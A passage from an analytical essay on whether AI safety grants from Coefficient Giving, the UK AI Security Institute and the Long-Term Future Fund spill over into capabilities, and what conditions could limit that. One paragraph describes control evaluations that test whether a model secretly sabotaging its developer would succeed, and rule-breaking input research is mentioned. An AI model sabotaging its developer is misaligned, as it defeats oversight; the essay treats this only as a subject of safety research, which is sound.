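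Coefficient Giving had a stronger argument, though it didn't present it as an answer to spillover. It expected companies to make their models more agentic and reduce obvious factual errors without a donor's help, so it wanted to fund improvements that companies might neglect. One example is reducing mild flattery, since flattery often pleases customers. This test of additionality favours skills with little commercial value.

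The test fits the sound-reasoning projects much better than the forecasting ones. Coefficient Giving cited evidence that forecasting accuracy rises with the compute used to train a model. It thought the best models might match superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, before 2030 even without special training. If so, a forecasting grant would mostly bring forward an ability that models would gain anyway, which limits both its harm and its benefit. Yet the funder was more confident about forecasting and expected to support more projects in that area. The evidence also suggests only that more capable models forecast better, not that training a model to forecast makes it more capable at other work.

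The limit on agentic abilities depended on the staff who reviewed proposals. Coefficient Giving judged projects mainly on how likely they were to succeed and how much they could improve important decisions, and it did not require applicants to explain how their work might advance capabilities. It wanted AI to help find evidence, among other steps, and a forecaster that searches for its own evidence is already a kind of agent.

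### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving told its newsletter readers about the call in December 2025. It stopped accepting applications on 7 February 2026, and on 25 February it announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund, which had run the call. It said it would still evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to support fewer than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, and Coefficient Giving now makes its key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI.

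None of these notices gives a reason for the closure. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published between the two announcements, doesn't mention it. The closure is therefore no evidence that the funder changed its mind about spillover.

Meanwhile, outsiders were arguing about whether forecasting grants do any good. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* puts the total from donors in the effective altruism movement at nearly $100 million and finds no clear improvement in decisions as a result. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed some very important decisions, but that many of the details were confidential. Another commenter thought this kind of forecasting should compete with AI safety projects for money and meet a higher standard. This debate matters for spillover because a grant that doesn't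 improve decisions can't justify even a small acceleration of AI.

### Larger programmes that don't mention spillover

Early in 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had started a much larger programme. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. According to the chief executive's letter, the call helped raise the funder's technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

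Open Philanthropy (2025) also published a long guide to the proposals it wanted. It has no test for spillover, but a few of its requirements would have limited it. Projects on getting models to reason in plain language had to go beyond what companies already had reason to do. For research on inputs that make a model break its developer's rules, Open Philanthropy excluded cases where the model misunderstood or made a mistake, because it expected those to disappear as companies made models more capable. Both rules direct money towards work that companies might not do themselves.

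Other requirements could increase spillover. In a control evaluation, researchers test whether a model that was secretly trying to sabotage its developer would succeed. Open Philanthropy required these evaluations to use tasks similar to valuable real work. Developers also need realistic work tasks with checkable results for commercial training, so they could leave out the sabotage and train on the rest. Open Philanthropy also preferred new training methods that had some chance of needing no more computing power than present ones. Developers are more likely to adopt a safe method if it needs little computing power, but a method that needed less than present ones would also speed up AI development.

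Open Philanthropy suggested that researchers might use interpretability to find the parts of a model's weights that are only noise, and that removing them could improve performance. It wanted this partly so that safety tests would show the most a model can do, and did not discuss the gain in capability as a risk. It also suggested tests of rule-breaking that would measure any loss of general capability. A similar test could detect spillover, but Open Philanthropy's concern was that safety methods might make a model worse.

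The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also does not list spillover among its published selection criteria. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the programme's total funding at £27 million. The institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. The expert reviewers who then examined full proposals may still have considered spillover.

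One of the three projects that AISI highlighted shows why funders should weigh the risk of capabilities spillover. Researchers at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. They hope to make the outcome of training easier to predict, which could help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. But they will also test whether a related change to the model's architecture makes training faster and improves performance, which every developer would want. Another highlighted project, from the non-profit LawZero, looks less likely to spill over. It includes a component for checking hypotheses, trained to act as little like an agent as possible.

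Several AI developers help pay for the Alignment Project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers. These companies are more likely to use the project's findings because they have a reason to follow research they paid for. They are also among the companies best able to turn a finding into a more capable model, and AISI mentions no limits on how backers may use the results.

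Funders also tend to leave out spillover when they describe their successes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists two agent benchmarks that evaluators use to look for dangerous abilities before a model's release. It also lists support for Theorem, a research non-profit that became a start-up and builds tools for proving that AI-written code is correct. Such proofs make code safer, but a tool that checks code reliably would also be an excellent grader for training a programming model. The article mentions no drawbacks, which is not very surprising in an appeal to new donors.

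### A call with some safeguards

Coefficient Giving did more to limit spillover when it called for proposals for better tests of dangerous abilities, also in early 2025. It asked for guidance on how to publish results without turning those abilities into targets for developers. It preferred tests of a specific danger, such as carrying out a cyberattack, to tests of general programming skill. It also required benchmark builders to keep a representative set of questions private and compare models' scores on the private and public sets.

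Some of Coefficient Giving's other preferences worked against these safeguards. It favoured tasks that give partial credit and let a model improve its work using feedback from an automatic grader. These features make a test more informative but also more useful for training. The abilities it most wanted to test included AI research and development, where a popular benchmark could do the most to speed up AI progress.

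The funder also invited research on whether training a model for one evaluation changes its performance on others. It wanted to know how evaluations can mislead, but the results would also help any funder trying to predict transfer between skills.

### Doubts at the Long-Term Future Fund

Grantmakers at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported individuals and small projects, have discussed the risk more frankly. In 2023 a potential donor said they would have given the fund $300,000 to $400,000 if they hadn't been worried that AI safety was a front for advancing capabilities.

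One grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that they couldn't promise a donation would do more good than harm. They doubted that anybody trying to improve the long-term future could be more than about 60 or 70% sure of succeeding, and said the most obvious way to fail was to advance capabilities more than safety. They guessed that their fund was more careful about this than most similar funders, but thought a donor with good judgement who cared only about avoiding capability gains could do better. They admitted that the fund had not kept good track of which past grants had done harm.

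A colleague who had recently evaluated many of the fund's AI safety applications was less worried about side effects. This grantmaker said that most capability advances made in the name of AI safety came from people directly trying to improve capabilities. The main possible exception was early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and helped make chatbots commercially viable.

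The colleague also guessed that research advances a goal about ten times as effectively when it aims at that goal directly. On that guess, $10 million of safety research would advance capabilities about as much as $1 million of capabilities research. The spillover from training environments may be larger, because an auditing environment can teach persistence and careful checking as directly as a commercial one does.

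Refusing a grant can also increase capabilities work. The colleague knew people who were applying to Anthropic's capabilities teams because they wanted a job close to safety and could find little else. This probably happens less now that funders have much more money, but it may still happen with specialists whose skills environment companies want.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive is more confident than the Long-Term Future Fund's grantmaker that safe bets exist. The chief executive's letter describes a policy of spreading AI grants across work that seems "robustly good" in many possible futures, but the grantmaker doubted anyone could find such work. A funder who shares that doubt has more reason to examine each grant for spillover and to check later whether any occurred.

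Such checks take time, and funders are trying to move faster. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025 and simplified its approval process to do so. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports even larger sums and faster decisions. To save time, a funder could reserve detailed checks for grants that produce tasks, graders or training data.

The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* introduces its replacement, which has a seed grant of about $1 million and a partly different scope. In *Closing the LTFF*, a member of the outgoing team writes that many promising grants, including some to companies, were legally complex or risked the reputation of the fund's host organisation. Coefficient Giving set a higher bar for companies in its forecasting call. A preference for non-profits might reduce spillover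 a little, since they have less reason to sell their tasks to every developer, though any tasks they publish would be free for all developers to use.

### Conditions a funder could attach

None of these funders has announced a grant specifically for an environment that trains a safety skill. Funders have tried some useful conditions on other grants, though, and could adapt them.

The simplest way to limit spillover is a narrow scope, which Coefficient Giving used in both its forecasting and evaluations funding calls. Naming only a subject isn't enough, because training on office tasks can improve a model's programming. The funder would do better to specify what the model must practise. For example, it could require a forecasting environment to supply the evidence, or an auditing environment to supply the software.

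A more direct condition is a transfer test before release. The grantee would train one copy of an open model on the new tasks and another on ordinary tasks instead, then compare them on work unrelated to safety. The funder would decide in advance how much better the first copy would have to perform to justify not publishing the environment.

The training for such a test would be affordable. Together AI's training run on R2E-Gym tasks used 64 chips for six days, or 9,216 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a run of that size would cost about $28,000. Three pairs of runs would cost about $166,000, less than 2% of a $10 million programme.

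Detecting a small effect would be harder. If each copy solves about half of 500 test problems, a difference of 3 percentage points could easily be chance. To detect a 2-point difference with reasonable confidence, the grantee would need about 5,000 problems, and more if training runs vary a lot. An open model might also respond differently from a developer's best one. No funder seems to have required a test like this, but even a rough one would detect a 10-point improvement in programming.

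A restricted licence could let a developer use the environment to train a separate auditor but not its main products. This restriction would be hard to enforce. Barber and Denain say that some developers build their own environments partly to keep their training priorities secret. Those developers would probably resist detailed reporting.

A funder could get some evidence by keeping a set of similar tasks private, as Coefficient Giving required for benchmarks. If a developer's main model did much better on the released tasks than on the private ones, the developer had probably trained it on the released tasks. But if the model had learned the general skill instead of memorising the tasks, it would do well on both sets, and the funder couldn't detect the training by comparing them. None of the funders discussed here describes a licence of this kind.

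A funder could limit spillover by supplying an environment to only one developer. Commercial suppliers already sell exclusive access, at four to five times the ordinary price, but safety funders don't seem to have tried it. At that price, money that would buy 10,000 tasks for five developers to share would buy only 2,000 to 2,500 for one developer's exclusive use. Counting each developer's use of a task separately, total use would fall from 50,000 to at most 2,500. Spillover would be much smaller, but so would the safety benefit. Exclusivity therefore improves the balance between safety benefit and spillover only if the chosen developer is unusually likely to use the tasks for safety. It also gives that developer an advantage over its rivals.

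The last option is to pay for researchers to use existing models instead of training new ones. Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for proposals covered access to companies' models, and Open Philanthropy expected to approve some of these grants faster. Like the auditing tools in AuditBench, this access can improve results without causing any transfer. But the funder has to keep paying for as long as the work continues, and good tools can't make up for all the judgement a model lacks.
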